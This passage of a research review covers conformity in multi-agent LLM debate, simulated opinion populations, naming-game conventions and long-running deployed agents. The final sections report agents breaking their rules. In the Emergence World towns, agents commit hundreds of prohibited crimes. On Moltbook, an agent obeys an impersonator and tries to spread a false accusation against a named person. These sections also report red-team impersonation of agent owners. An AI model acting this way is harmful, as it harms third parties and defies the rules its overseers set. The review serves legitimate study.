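Voting is different because it combines independent attempts. On a question with two options, five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time will produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If a debate first brings all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the vote's accuracy falls to 60%.

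The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the reasons given for them, so it can't show that reasons have no effect. The experiments give the proof some support, because the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round. When the researchers stopped agents from changing an answer once it was correct, accuracy on a formal logic test rose from 50.0% to 68.3% after five rounds. An ordinary debate couldn't use this method, which requires knowing the answers in advance, but the result shows that the agents found many correct answers and then abandoned them.

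### Separating reasons from numbers

An agent that changes its answer in a debate may be responding to an argument, or it might have changed its answer anyway if asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates these possibilities by having agents reconsider alone, see only their peers' positions, or see their peers' reasoning as well. The second condition shows the effect of positions alone, and the third shows what the reasoning adds.

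*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) used similar controls and found that most of the drop in disagreement after one round came from agents reconsidering their own answers and following the answers they were shown. The full debate reduced disagreement only slightly more than seeing the answers did. Isenberg's review of human groups found that arguments tended to matter more than comparison with other members, but those experiments mostly concerned choices and opinions, so the results are not directly comparable.

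The influence may not need several speakers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating a single assertion could rival the effect of a genuine majority. When models abandoned a correct answer, they gave the new wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06.

The probability a model gives an answer doesn't reveal everything the model represents internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested agents on questions that require an intermediate fact to reach the answer, and found signs of the original intermediate fact in the activations of agents that had given in to the majority. The signs remained in all four models when the researchers hid or removed the agent's earlier answer, so the agents weren't just reading it back from the transcript. Agents may therefore go along with a group without discarding the information behind their first answer, so a debate's apparent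 consensus can overstate how many agents were persuaded.

Hiding their own earlier answers from Qwen3.5-4B agents also raised the share that gave in, from 8% to 89%. Seeing those answers apparently anchored the agents to them, somewhat as agents in Friedkin and Johnsen's model hold on to their first opinions.

Stronger models are better at resisting a wrong majority, but they still sometimes follow it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compared 12 models on nine tasks. Models that solved more than 70% of the questions on their own followed a unanimous wrong majority about 10% of the time, compared with 32% for the people in Asch's experiments. Their rate fell to about 5% when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

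*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every model it tested. The models readily adopted an answer close to their own but rarely a distant one, much as agents do in bounded-confidence models. Ten peers were often no more effective than five. The study suggests that a few agents could move a model further by proposing a series of small, plausible steps. In bounded-confidence models, repeated influence can't move anyone beyond the group's starting range, but scripted peers that keep shifting their position could move a model past it.

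### When debate improves accuracy

*Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that debate may expose errors but may also suppress a correct minority. The case for debate is strongest when the agents make different mistakes. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested pairs of different models on finding errors in another model's answers. They calculated that if a judge always sided with whichever agent was right, the pairs would make 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better agent alone.

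How well the agents did in a debate depended on what the researchers asked them to do. Agents that sought consensus repeated each other's points, and a stronger agent often dropped a correct judgement to agree with a weaker one. These pairs performed at about the average of their two members. Agents that competed to convince a judge misrepresented evidence and overstated their confidence. Four of the six competing pairs scored 14 to 45 points lower on error detection than their better member.

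In a third method, the researchers asked agents to supply missing evidence, accept each other's correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims, while software checked their quotations against the source. This was the only method tested that improved on the better single agent on average. It also beat repeated sampling from one agent at the same cost.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference in terms of what each method rewards. In a consensus-seeking debate, an agent's payoff is the probability that the two answers match, P(Y_A = Y_B), which it can raise just by copying. In the collaborative version, the payoff is

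I(Y; m | X, M)

This is the information that the agent's message m adds about the correct answer Y, beyond the initial evidence X and the earlier messages M, so repeating a point adds nothing. In practice, however, agents receive instructions rather than these payoffs, and Wynn and colleagues' payoff prompt did not prevent harmful changes. The quotation checks may therefore account for some of the improvement.

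Debate also needs someone to disagree openly. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites work in which a single correct dissenter sharply reduced yielding to the majority, and *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports a similar result in its title. But dissent doesn't help every model. In Weng and colleagues' benchmark, when trusted peers gave wrong answers, Qwen2 72B abandoned correct answers more often if one of those peers dissented, with its losses rising from about 30% to 40%.

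## Simulated populations: opinions and shared conventions

Debates in small groups usually stop after a few rounds and often concern questions with a right answer. To study how opinions develop in larger groups over longer periods, researchers simulate populations of ten to a thousand agents, nearly always instances of one model. The agents exchange messages or choices and report their positions. Most opinion studies also give each agent a persona, because instances of one model would otherwise start out almost alike.

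### Early simulations

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents personas that included an age, an occupation, political views and a starting opinion on a claim. The 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a government conspiracy, each had a clear answer, and the researchers wrote a true and a false version of each claim. Opinions ran from −2 to 2, with two agents starting at each of the five values. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another reacted to it, and a separate model converted the reaction into a new opinion score.

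In some runs, the researchers also gave the agents a confirmation bias. In the strong version, they told the agents to believe only information that supported their beliefs and to dismiss everything else.

| Claim | Confirmation bias | Final mean | Final dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

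Every run started with a mean of 0 and a dispersion of 1.49. Without the added bias, the agents converged and moved toward the accurate answer, whatever their personas. This is drift with convergence, not group polarization, because the group had no initial leaning.

The agents also tended slightly to reject claims in general. Without bias, the two means centre on about −0.4. They would centre on zero if accuracy were the only influence and equally strong for true and false claims. The wording may have contributed, since every claim began with "Theory XYZ claims that", which sounds doubtful.

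When agents were instructed to show strong confirmation bias, the dispersion of their opinions stayed close to its starting value. Chuang and colleagues call this fragmentation and note that it matches older mathematical models. But the agents' personas already gave them different opinions, and the instruction mainly kept them from converging.

In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2025), Cau and colleagues found that agents moved toward agreement over many rounds of debate. They attribute this convergence to an asymmetry between accepting and rejecting what the agents heard. They distinguish this bias from sycophancy and report that fallacious arguments also had a measurable effect.

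A simple formula shows how such a bias produces agreement. Suppose a listener accepts a message with probability p and moves a fraction a of the way toward the speaker, or rejects it with probability q and moves the same distance away. The expected gap between them after one message is

new gap = old gap × [1 − a(p − q)]

If a is 0.25, p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the gap shrinks by an average of 10% per message. The agents would move apart only if they rejected messages more often than they accepted them.

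### Like-minded links

In Chuang and colleagues' simulation, any agent could meet any other, but other researchers restricted which agents could interact. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reported that agents surrounded by similar opinions could move to extreme stances. In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) placed 50 GPT-4o mini agents in small-world, scale-free and random networks. In a small-world network, most links are within tight local groups, but short paths connect the whole population. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have far more links than the other agents.

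Each simulated day, the agents read opinions from their neighbours, summarized them in memory and updated their own position on a scale from −2 to 2. A recommender showed each agent only the opinions of neighbours within two points of its own position. A neutral agent could therefore see the opinions of all its neighbours, but an agent at 2 could not see any from neighbours below 0.

After 30 days, the small-world and scale-free networks contained a few large clusters of similar opinions, while the random network contained many small ones. Agents in the first two networks also came to resemble their neighbours more closely. Wang and colleagues report that the echo-chamber effect remained when they removed the recommender, so the links alone may cause some of it. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* reports that a 2025 study by Piao and colleagues found something similar, with human-like polarization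 emerging from interaction in a network.

Neighbours can agree with each other without holding extreme opinions. To show whether a cluster is also extreme, a study has to report both the similarity between neighbours and the spread of opinion across the population, as Wang and colleagues do.

The exact figures from such simulations are fragile. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports that even rerunning the echo-chamber study's original code gave different numbers from the published ones, though the general trends held. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends checking whether results still hold after changes to homophily, the choice of hubs, how often agents are active, and how much they remember and read.

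### Discussion compared with answering alone

The study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues is the most informative so far on opinion populations, because it compares six models under the same conditions and includes a no-discussion control. Ten agents discussed government subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. Each had a one-sentence persona, from a rural mechanic who doubted that the cars were practical to a technology optimist who already owned one. Their initial stances were evenly spaced on a scale from −1 to 1.

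In each round, every agent wrote a statement after reading everyone's statements from the round before. It then rated six sentences from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three sentences supported subsidies and three opposed them. With equal weights, the stance is

x = (1/6) × the sum of sₖ(qₖ − 4)/3

where qₖ is the rating of sentence k, and sₖ is 1 if the sentence supports subsidies and −1 if it opposes them. An agent that gives 6 to each supporting sentence and 3 to each opposing one scores 0.5. An agent that gives 7 to everything scores 0, so a habit of agreeing with any statement doesn't look like support.

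In the control, agents with the same personas answered the same questions for 20 rounds and could see their own earlier answers, but they wrote no statements and received nothing from other agents. Dispersion started at 0.47, and the table gives its final values. Four of the control figures are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Difference |
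|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

The discussion column shows convergence in all six models, to varying degrees, but the control shows that talking doesn't fully explain it for most of them. Opus 5 agents converged just as much alone. About four-fifths of Sonnet 4.5's convergence also happened without discussion. Sonnet 5 agents' dispersion fell in both conditions, but they ended further apart when they talked.

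For GPT-4.1, by contrast, the drop in dispersion during discussion understates the social effect. The drop was only 0.13, but the agents spread out when alone, so discussion left them much closer together than they would otherwise have been. Agents that amplify their own earlier answers would spread out in this way, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

Agents in the control neither read peers' statements nor write their own, so some of the difference between the columns may come from writing. The researchers also ran each condition only a few times. However, the models fell in nearly the same order on a second issue, the four-day work week, with a correlation of 0.95 between their final dispersions on the two issues.

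Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also checked which mathematical model best predicted how each population moved. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule, which is averaging with an anchor, best fitted GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Gemini's agents moved more as if drawn to a common point at −0.29, and Sonnet 5's as if drawn to the ends of the scale. The best fit for a given language model could change with the topic. On the four-day week, Sonnet 5 fitted the anchored rule and Gemini fitted attraction to the ends.

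Pokharel and Dantu cite another 2026 study, by He and colleagues, that also found language-model opinions largely consistent with the anchored rule. That rule requires opinions to stay within the range of the group's starting opinions, but in Pokharel and Dantu's own experiments only some model families did so.

### Homophily and group identity

The researchers next changed who influenced whom. Under selective attention, each agent read the statements, named the peers it took seriously and heard only from them. The agents never saw each other's scores. A homophily index compares the stances of the peers an agent dropped with those of the peers it kept. A positive value means that the dropped peers were further from the agent's own stance than the kept peers were.

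In a separate condition, agents received a group label based on their initial stance. They heard what each group believed and gave more weight to their own group, though they could change groups.

| Model | Homophily index | Final dispersion, selective attention | Final dispersion, group identity | Final dispersion, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
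| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

GPT-4.1 agents strongly preferred like-minded peers, and two clusters persisted. Sonnet 5 agents showed a similar preference but ended slightly closer together than when they heard everyone, so preferring like-minded peers doesn't guarantee lasting division. The other Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol chose peers almost without regard to stance, so the like-minded links that some simulations impose may not form when agents choose their own peers.

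Group identity had the largest effect. GPT-4.1's dispersion rose from 0.47 to 0.58 in this condition, but it rose to 0.60 when the same agents answered alone, so the increase can't be attributed to group identity, despite the paper's conclusion that GPT-4.1 "polarizes outright" here. Sonnet 5 provides better evidence, because its dispersion stayed at the initial 0.47 under group identity but fell to 0.27 when agents answered alone and to 0.36 in ordinary discussion. The group labels preserved disagreement that would otherwise have shrunk, and they had a smaller effect of the same kind on Opus 5.

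### Agents told to hold firm

The personas in these runs had leanings but no strong commitments. For another set of runs, the researchers wrote personas for five firm supporters and five firm opponents, including a climate scientist who considered subsidies a moral necessity and the head of a taxpayers' union who opposed large public spending on principle. All of them began within 0.7 of neutral.

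| Model | Dispersion with discussion | Dispersion without discussion | Agents still on their side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent of all five models stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. With discussion, many Opus 5 agents abandoned theirs. About 20% crossed the midpoint, and the remaining 20% presumably ended exactly on it. The average Opus 5 agent moved 0.51 with discussion and 0.26 without. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this loss of an assigned stance "alignment drift". It is a form of convergence, the opposite of radicalization, and is the clearest social effect in the study.

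GPT-4.1's supporters moved the other way, from an average of 0.67 to 0.91. Taken alone, this looks like group polarization within one camp, but their opponents probably did not do the same. With five agents on each side, a dispersion of 0.75 means the two camps' averages can't be more than about 1.5 apart, so the opponents' average can't have been much beyond −0.6.

The control also makes it doubtful that discussion radicalized the supporters. GPT-4.1's agents reached a dispersion of 0.85 when they heard from nobody, so the population moved further apart in isolation than in debate. The supporters' average in the control would resolve this, but the study reports only the dispersion of the whole population.

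Finally, the researchers started every agent at zero with a persona that favoured neither side. After 30 rounds, dispersion was about 0.03, whether the agents heard everyone or only the peers they chose. GPT-4.1's preference for like-minded peers also disappeared, since there were no differences of opinion. The researchers also tried stronger conditions in the main set-up, such as letting each agent hear only the peer it found most compelling, but no population split. They therefore claim only that discussion can maintain or amplify an existing division, not that it can create one.

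### A minority that never changes its mind

A population's opinions can also shift because a few members never change theirs. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, simulated 50 Llama 3.2 agents that all read one another's opinions and reasons. Up to ten of them kept a fixed opinion of 2 on a scale from −2 to 2. The others started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by at most one point in each of ten rounds.

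Berjawi and colleagues compared the results with a Friedkin–Johnsen model in which ordinary agents give half the weight to their first opinion. The table also includes a calculation for plain averaging, in which the ordinary agents' opinions start at an average of zero and each ordinary agent adopts the mean of the other 49 opinions every round. All figures are average shifts among the ordinary agents.

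| Fixed agents | Averaging, half stubborn | Plain averaging | Llama 3.2 on AI regulation | Llama 3.2 on three other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.61 to 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 1.05 to 1.55 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.46 | 1.20 | 1.51 to 1.88 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.62 to 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.89 to 1.92 |

Berjawi and colleagues describe the pattern as bias amplification because the Llama agents moved much further than the half-stubborn model predicts. But on AI regulation, the agents moved less than plain averaging predicts. Under plain averaging, a few agents who never change their opinion will eventually pull the whole group to their position without any amplification. The result may show only that Llama agents hold on to their first opinions less firmly than agents in the half-stubborn model do.

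On the other three topics (vaccine mandates, stricter immigration policy and aggressive climate action), the agents moved substantially toward agreeing with the proposal even with no fixed agents present. A left-leaning model would be unlikely to drift toward stricter immigration policy, so a habit of agreeing with proposals is a more likely explanation. However, that habit doesn't explain why the agents stayed put on AI regulation. The questionnaire on electric vehicles guards against the habit by including sentences on both sides, whereas Berjawi and colleagues used a single scale.

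The ordinary agents also began to write more like the fixed ones, even when their opinions shifted only moderately. Style spread in a similar way in Ko and Geiping's debates.

### Personality

*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* tested whether the mix of personalities in a population affects how it divides. The study covers 991 simulations, mostly of 100 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B or small Qwen models. The agents posted, replied and followed one another on a simulated social network for 30 rounds. Every five rounds, the researcher privately asked them to rate their opinions on a scale from −3 to 3. Each agent's instructions described its levels of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness (a tendency to cooperate and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and distress).

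Agreeable populations converged on more extreme positions than populations with average personalities. The variance of their opinions was lower by about 0.47, from a baseline of 1.26, and their average distance from neutral was higher by about 0.21, from a baseline of 1.30. They also replied less often to agents on the other side, in 25 of 598 replies compared with 72 of 435 in the average populations. In a representative run on gun control, 98% of agents ended on one side.

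Neurotic populations also became more extreme but did not converge, and ended the corresponding run split 51% to 49%. The same model can therefore produce a one-sided consensus or a split, depending on the characters it plays.

Agreeable populations come closer to human group polarization than most others described here, and assistants tend to be agreeable by default. However, these figures compare different kinds of population at the end of the run, so they don't show how far each population moved from its starting point or how far it would have moved without discussion.

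The researcher did check whether two other parts of the design might have produced the results. The recommender favoured posts by agents with similar opinions, but removing this preference changed almost nothing. The private survey also reminded agents of their last answer and told them the average opinion in the posts they had seen, which is itself a form of influence. Without this information, opinions became more extreme, but most of the main effects remained.

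Variety of personality mattered more than any single trait. Populations with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions, but their members were less separated into camps and replied more often to agents in other camps. Populations with similar personalities formed echo chambers even though their members disagreed little. So two common measures of polarization, the range of opinions and the separation into camps, can move in opposite directions in the same population.

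### The naming game

Some questions have no right answer, and all that matters is that everyone chooses alike, as with driving on the left or right. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents could settle such questions with nobody in charge. They used the naming game, which researchers had already played with people:

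1. Software picks two of the 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name from a list of ten letters, which appear in a new random order each time.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers its last five games, including both players' choices and the points.

The agents are never told about a wider population or asked to reach a common name. All four models still reached one, three of them by round 15. So did populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from all 26 letters.

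Some letters won much more often than others, whereas each would win equally often if they were interchangeable. This is partly because agents have preferences before their first game. With the full alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the populations. However, some populations favoured particular letters even when agents with no history showed no clear preference.

Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a game with only two names, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After one game, agents nearly always kept a name that had matched and switched after a mismatch, and M's average share was 48.7%. The asymmetry appeared in the third game, after particular histories:

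| First two games | Next choice | Same history with Q and M swapped | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | M, 84.8% | Played Q against M, then M against Q | Q, 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q against M | M, 93.6% | Matched on M, then played M against Q | Q, 84.1% |

If the model treated the names alike, the two percentages in each row would be the same. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M rose to 56.3%. Other agents then encountered M more often, so they had more successful games with it, until everyone used M.

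Ashery and colleagues call this bias collective because testing agents that have no history doesn't reveal it. The bias still comes from how a single agent responds to what it remembers, so a researcher could find it by showing one agent scripted histories, without running a population. But it is hard to know which histories to test, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with more names and longer memories.

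### Overturning a convention

Once a population had agreed on a name, it usually kept it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the other name, and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. In an earlier comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group, and estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%.

For the language models, the share of committed agents needed to replace an established name ranged from 2% to 67%. Llama 3 70B needed the smallest share, a single agent in a population of 48. Llama 2 70B needed the largest, a majority of 16 out of 24 agents. Replacing a name that the model tended to favour took more committed agents than replacing one it didn't. In Llama 3.1 populations, the less favoured name was so unstable that agents abandoned it without any committed agents.

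In dynamical systems terms, both names can be attractors, but the favoured one has a larger basin of attraction. How easily a convention can be overturned therefore depends on both the convention and the model, so a tipping point measured in one experiment is a poor guide to the tipping point in another.

### Agreement among a thousand agents

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the naming game's points for matching, its memory and its pairwise games. Half of the agents started with one meaningless label, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". One agent at a time received a list of every other agent's current label, with the agents listed under random names, and stated which label it wanted to support. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reported on the study when *Science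 Advances* published it.

Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, so that m is 1 or −1 when everyone agrees. For nearly all ten models, the probability of choosing the first option followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the majority force. If 60% of the group supports the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then chooses that option about 60% of the time, roughly as if it were copying a randomly chosen member. An agent with β = 3 chooses it 77% of the time, so it exaggerates the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up.

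If β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Above 1, a majority forms, but reaching unanimity also depends on the size of the group. Even when everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters is then about Ne^(−2β). This falls below one when

β > ½ ln N

which is the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive. At β = 2, for example, 1.8% of agents dissent at any time. That amounts to about one agent in a group of 50, so the group often reaches unanimity by chance, but 18 in a group of 1,000.

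Most models also followed the majority less strongly in larger groups. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group that each model could bring to agreement in a reasonable time:

| Model | Estimated largest group |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 |

Groups of 50 agents running on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never agreed in 20 simulations, while those running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always did. There is less evidence for the largest groups, since the average time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from one run and the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is inferred from its majority force. De Marzo and colleagues compare these group sizes with Dunbar's number, a debated limit of around 200 on the size of informal human groups. But people in such groups maintain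 relationships, whereas each agent here reads a list of letters. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

In a further simulation, 150 Llama 3 70B agents ended up in smaller, stable groups because the researchers separated the supporters of the two options whenever a group failed to agree. The simulation shows that smaller groups agree more easily, but not that agents divide into opposed groups on their own.

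With only two options, agreement and extremity are also impossible to tell apart. When everyone chooses "k", m reaches the end of its scale even though no agent holds a stronger view than before. A tendency to exaggerate the majority may still matter for real opinions, since it could turn a slight lead for one side into unanimity.

### Preference against majority

De Marzo and colleagues chose meaningless labels because models prefer some words to others. When the options were "yes" and "no", the preference for "yes" was so strong that agents sometimes answered "yes" against a unanimous majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies this conflict between conformity and preference in nine models and reports that conformity can trap a population in a position its members would not choose on their own.

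Adding a fixed preference h to the earlier formula shows how this can happen:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm + h)]

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.3. An agent facing an evenly divided group chooses its preferred option about 65% of the time. A large population, however, has two stable outcomes. In one, about 99% of agents choose the preferred option. In the other, about 95% choose the option they like less, because the majority's influence outweighs their own preference.

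The two outcomes divide at the point where about 65% of agents support the less preferred option. If committed agents push the population past that point, it will continue to the bad outcome and stay there even after those agents leave. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports tipping points of this kind, where a small number of hostile agents can cause a lasting change. Testing one agent at a time, or a population that starts evenly divided, would show only that agents prefer the better option.

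## Agents interacting for days or weeks

In the simulated populations, researchers decided what the agents discussed, for how many rounds, and who heard whom. Other agents have run for days or weeks with memories, tools and fewer restrictions. Their behaviour has included things a 30-turn conversation is too short for, such as long projects, recruitment and crime. But none of the cases below had a no-discussion control, so it is harder to tell how much the agents influenced each other and what they would have done anyway.

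### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran around the clock for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to break them. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a chat service. Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the other four ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. All six used OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model long-term memory, tools and scheduled check-ins.

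People can easily mistake human influence for interaction between agents. In one incident, some of the agents appeared to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It turned out that a user had been stepping in every few messages and making them write more.

The researchers then created a loop deliberately. They told two of the Kimi agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. Many self-conversations shrink into farewells or emoji, but Ash and Flux designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a reusable skill. The opening question was about coordination, and their instructions required them to keep asking questions, so this is weak evidence of what they would have done unprompted. It does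 suggest that agents with files to work on can find work to do after they run out of things to discuss.

In another attempt, Flux ended up talking to itself. Discord labelled Flux's own messages with its user ID, and Flux mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy. Ash identified the mistake but did not step in, and Flux resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

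The study's clearest case of mutual reinforcement involves two agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher emailed both from his own address, claimed to be their owner, and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents dismissed the email as a trick. They then asked for confirmation from the same Discord account that it was genuine. After receiving it, they congratulated each other, and one described the other's matching verdict as "good redundancy".

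The agents were right about the email, but their check could not have exposed an impostor, who would have given the same answer. The second agent's verdict also added little, since both agents ran on the same model and trusted the same account. However, each agent had rejected the email before they discussed it, and nobody measured their confidence before and after, so the discussion may not have changed anything.

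On another occasion, contact made an agent more careful. A researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner reminded them to check their email, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, and Doug warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same approach on both of them. Mira had not known about the request to Doug, which gave it a new reason to change, and it agreed to stop complying with such requests. The pair converged on the more cautious position.

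Agents also passed on ideas that people had planted. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server, and kept the ability to edit it. Ash later shared the constitution with another agent, Jarvis, without being told to. An observer who saw only that exchange might have thought the agents had invented the constitution.

### Moltbook

The source of an idea is even harder to identify on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and intended only for AI agents. Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. Shapira and colleagues report 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks. Registrations don't show how many agents were active or how many people ran them.

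*When Agents Talk* (2026) sorted posts into topics. Its percentages imply a sample of about 5,000. These are some of the less common topics:

| Topic | Posts | Average comments | Average upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster behaviour | 19 | 651 | 3.9 |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 18 | 724 | 2.9 |
| Independent infrastructure for agents | 18 | 760 | 6.7 |
| Agents working overnight | 17 | 3,444 | 232.6 |
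| Asking permission or acting alone | 15 | 737 | 5.4 |
| Trust and security | 15 | 815 | 54.9 |

The agents discussed at least 80 topics, including poker strategy and code review. A population in a single attractor would probably not produce this much variety. But the number of topics also depends on how finely the method divides them, and three of the topics in the table are about how independently agents should act.

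Most of the posts in the table drew hundreds of comments but only a few upvotes. The many comments may be due more to how the agents' software works than to lively debate. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and an owner could easily add "reply to posts" to that checklist.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes, a more unequal distribution than those observed in human social systems. In averaging models, such inequality can pull a whole group toward its most influential members. But upvotes measure popularity, and a popular post may not have changed any reader's position.

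Some posts describe shared projects that may never have existed. By the end of January, an agent called void_watcher had announced Moltspeak 0.1, a language that six agents had supposedly designed while arguing about whether it should exist. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that version 0.2 never appeared. The same agent claimed to have created three others to debate relations between humans and AI, and said they had failed to resolve the issues. A language model can easily invent such collaborations, so these posts alone are not evidence of collective activity.

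A private vocabulary can likewise belong to a single agent. *Autoreflection* traces the term "LP_est" to a post about boredom. The agent that wrote the post used the term again in another post and in a reply. Researchers would have to find other agents using a term to show that it had become a convention, as names did in the naming game.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. This describes the site's design, but people still choose each agent's personality and instructions. Most actions by the six agents in Shapira and colleagues' study began with a human request, and the agents rarely used the features that let them act on their own initiative. One agent, Ash, did autonomously post an account of its first week on Moltbook. But a researcher posing as Ash's owner later told it to spread a false accusation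 against a named person and to ask other agents to write about it on Moltbook. Ash tried, but its post didn't appear on the site because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. If other agents had repeated the accusation, it could have looked like a rumour that began among them.

These six agents show that the text of a post is a poor guide to whether a person or an agent had the idea, but six is too few to estimate how much of Moltbook's content people steered.

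The software could also produce recurring themes even if agents don't influence each other. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) criticizes earlier research on Moltbook for not tracing its patterns to the agent architecture that produced them. OpenClaw inserts several configuration files, including SOUL and IDENTITY, into the model's input on every turn. An agent that rereads a description of its character before each post might write about identity whether or not other agents do. Researchers could test this by comparing ordinary agents with agents that can post but can't read anyone else's posts.

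### Emergence World

Emergence World is a simulated town in which a single operator sets the conditions. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* compares five such worlds with ten agents each. The agents had the same roles in every world, such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. They had memories and diaries, received live news, and had to earn energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for punching, intimidating and setting fires.

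Four of the worlds ran on one model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture. The figures below cover about 15 days. Gizmodo reported the proposals in the Gemini and GPT-5 mini worlds.

| World | Recorded crimes | Outcome | Votes and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived | 98% of 332 votes in favour, on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end | 27% of 26 proposals failed |
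| Mixed models | 352 | Seven agents died | 55–85% alignment |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Collapse after about four days | 55–85% alignment |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | All agents died within seven days | Two proposals |

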